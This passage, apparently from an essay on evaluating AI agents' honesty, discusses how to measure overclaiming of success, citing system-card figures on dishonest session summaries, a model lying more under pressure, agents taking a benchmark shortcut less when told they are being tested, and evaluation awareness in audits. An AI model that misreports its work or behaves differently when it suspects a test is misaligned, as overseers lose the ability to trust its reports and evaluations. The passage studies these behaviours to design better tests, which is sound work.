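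Any agent that ignores the evidence has an average error rate of 50%, because if it claims success in a share c of cases whatever the trace contains, its two error rates are 1 − c and c. If all 100 tasks were counted together instead, its error rate would depend on how many of them had proof. An agent that never claims success would then be wrong in 40% of cases, but in only 10% if 90 of the tasks had no proof.

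A company can weight the two errors differently if one does more harm, but it should still publish both rates. An average of 7.5% could also come from an agent that never overclaims and withholds 15% of its confirmed successes.

Published figures often measure only overclaiming or only underclaiming. *MExAS* (2026), a test of whether agents can search a collection exhaustively, includes an audit of 300 final messages. Two OpenAI models working in Codex did not acknowledge that their search might be incomplete in 184 of 200 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned some caveat about its method in another 27. Opus was more forthcoming, but counting acknowledgements doesn't show whether an agent adds a caveat only when its search is incomplete or does so every time.

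### What developers' system cards measure

Developers publish some measurements of this behaviour in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scores "false completion claims". According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 does too, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic.

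Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from the Fable 5 card for a test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest a large improvement on this task.

The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of report. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. One possible reason is that a failed test shows up in the session, but nothing there alerts the agent to an unopened file, just as nothing alerts it to a missing subscription figure.

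The summary test also covers only sessions that went badly. A model that described every session as a failure would score 0%, so the test needs a matching set of sessions in which everything worked.

Pressure on the model can also change the result. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often lied when instructed to. A developer that tests only with neutral requests would miss this, so some test requests should come from a manager who plainly wants good news.

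### A test for downstream goals

Smyth and colleagues survey tests that compare agents' claims about their own work with what the agents did or the state they left behind. One test compares a declared plan with the tool calls that followed, and another checks whether agents opened files one at a time as instructed. None of these measures whether an agent overstates its effect on revenue or adoption. A test for that could have three parts.

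In the matched tasks, the designers would give an agent the same request, page and early clicks several times, changing only which outcome data it can open. These tasks are set in the past so that the outcome data can already exist.

| Data the agent can open | What it should report | Overclaim | Underclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large randomised test that the new page won | The gain and how uncertain it is | "This proves every redesign pays off." | "It may or may not have helped." |
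| Billing figures that rose, with no control group | The rise, and that its cause is unknown | "The redesign raised subscriptions." | "I don't know whether subscriptions rose." |
| No billing figures | The missing data, and a forecast | "Subscriptions are rising." | "Nothing suggests that the page will help." |

Only the data changes between the versions, so any difference in the agent's claims must come from the data or from chance, and repeated runs can rule out chance. An agent that writes the same cheerful report in all three cases is ignoring the evidence. The designers can again average the two error rates, comparing how often the agent reports an outcome with and without the figures. They should include cases where subscriptions fell, because otherwise an agent could score well by reporting good news whenever it finds a billing file.

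**Readers' conclusions.** A report can lead readers to expect too much even if every statement in it is true. "The page is live and all tests pass" contains no claim about subscriptions, so a scorer who only checks each claim separately would find nothing wrong with it. The designers could show each report to people in the principal's position and ask, "Going by this report, how likely is it that the redesign will raise subscriptions?" and "Would you buy the advertising?" If readers answer 70% on average when the evidence supports 32%, the report overclaims by 38 percentage points.

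Other readers should see only the request, with no report. If they already expect a 70% chance of success, the report failed to correct the false impression rather than creating it, and the company would still make the wrong decision. Several people need to read each report because readers interpret the same words very differently. Once the designers have enough human answers, they could check whether a language model predicts those answers well enough to replace some readers.

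**Forecasts.** The agent also states the probability that a named outcome will happen by a named date, and the designers calculate the forecast's Brier score once the result is known. As in training, old A/B tests would let them do this immediately because the results already exist. Other forecasters should predict the same results, including one that always gives the base rate, because the agent's forecasts add nothing if they score no better than the base rate.

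Differences between the results of the three parts can show where a problem lies. For example, an agent might forecast well when asked for a number but still write reports that leave readers far too hopeful. The developer would then know that the problem is in the agent's writing, not its forecasting.

### What could distort the results

People can disagree about what the evidence supports. With the same rise in clicks, different base rates gave the redesign anywhere from a 19% to a 57% chance of success, so a forecast of 50% could be an overclaim or a fair reading. Test designers can avoid this by using simulated companies. Suppose a program generates thousands of redesigns, of which 15% work, and clicks rise at the usual rates, 80% for redesigns that work and 30% for those that don't. The correct forecast after a rise in clicks is then known to be 32%. The agent would need those rates,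 or records from which to estimate them. This tests whether the agent reasons properly from known rates, but not whether it can find good ones for a real company.

When scoring real reports, scorers can put disputed claims in a separate category and show how much those claims could change the result. On tau2-bench, 36% of failures were false successes and 21% were unclear. The true rate of false successes is therefore between 36%, if none of the unclear cases were false successes, and 56%, if all of them were.

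The agent may also behave differently because it suspects a test. peralice added one sentence to the start of a coding task that offered a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one environment and a very obvious hint, and it measured cheating, not reporting. But an agent that cheats less when it suspects a test might also report more carefully.

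cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a related measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

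A matched test could arouse such suspicion more in one version than in the other, since a missing billing file may look more like a trap than a complete one does. The designers could use real requests from companies and vary only the agent's permissions, which often differ in practice. They could also compare the results with a sample of reports from ordinary use.

Forecasts are also hard to check because few outcomes are available. Suppose an agent gives each of 20 redesigns a 32% chance of success. Even if the agent is perfectly calibrated, the share that succeed could easily fall anywhere between about 12% and 52%. To measure the success rate to within 5 percentage points, the company would need around 330 results, which would take more than 16 years at 20 redesigns a year. Pooling old tests from many companies would be faster.

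A company can run the other two parts of the test without waiting for outcomes. It could remove the billing figures from half of a set of finished jobs, have the agent write its reports again, and find out within a day whether the agent still claims that subscriptions rose.
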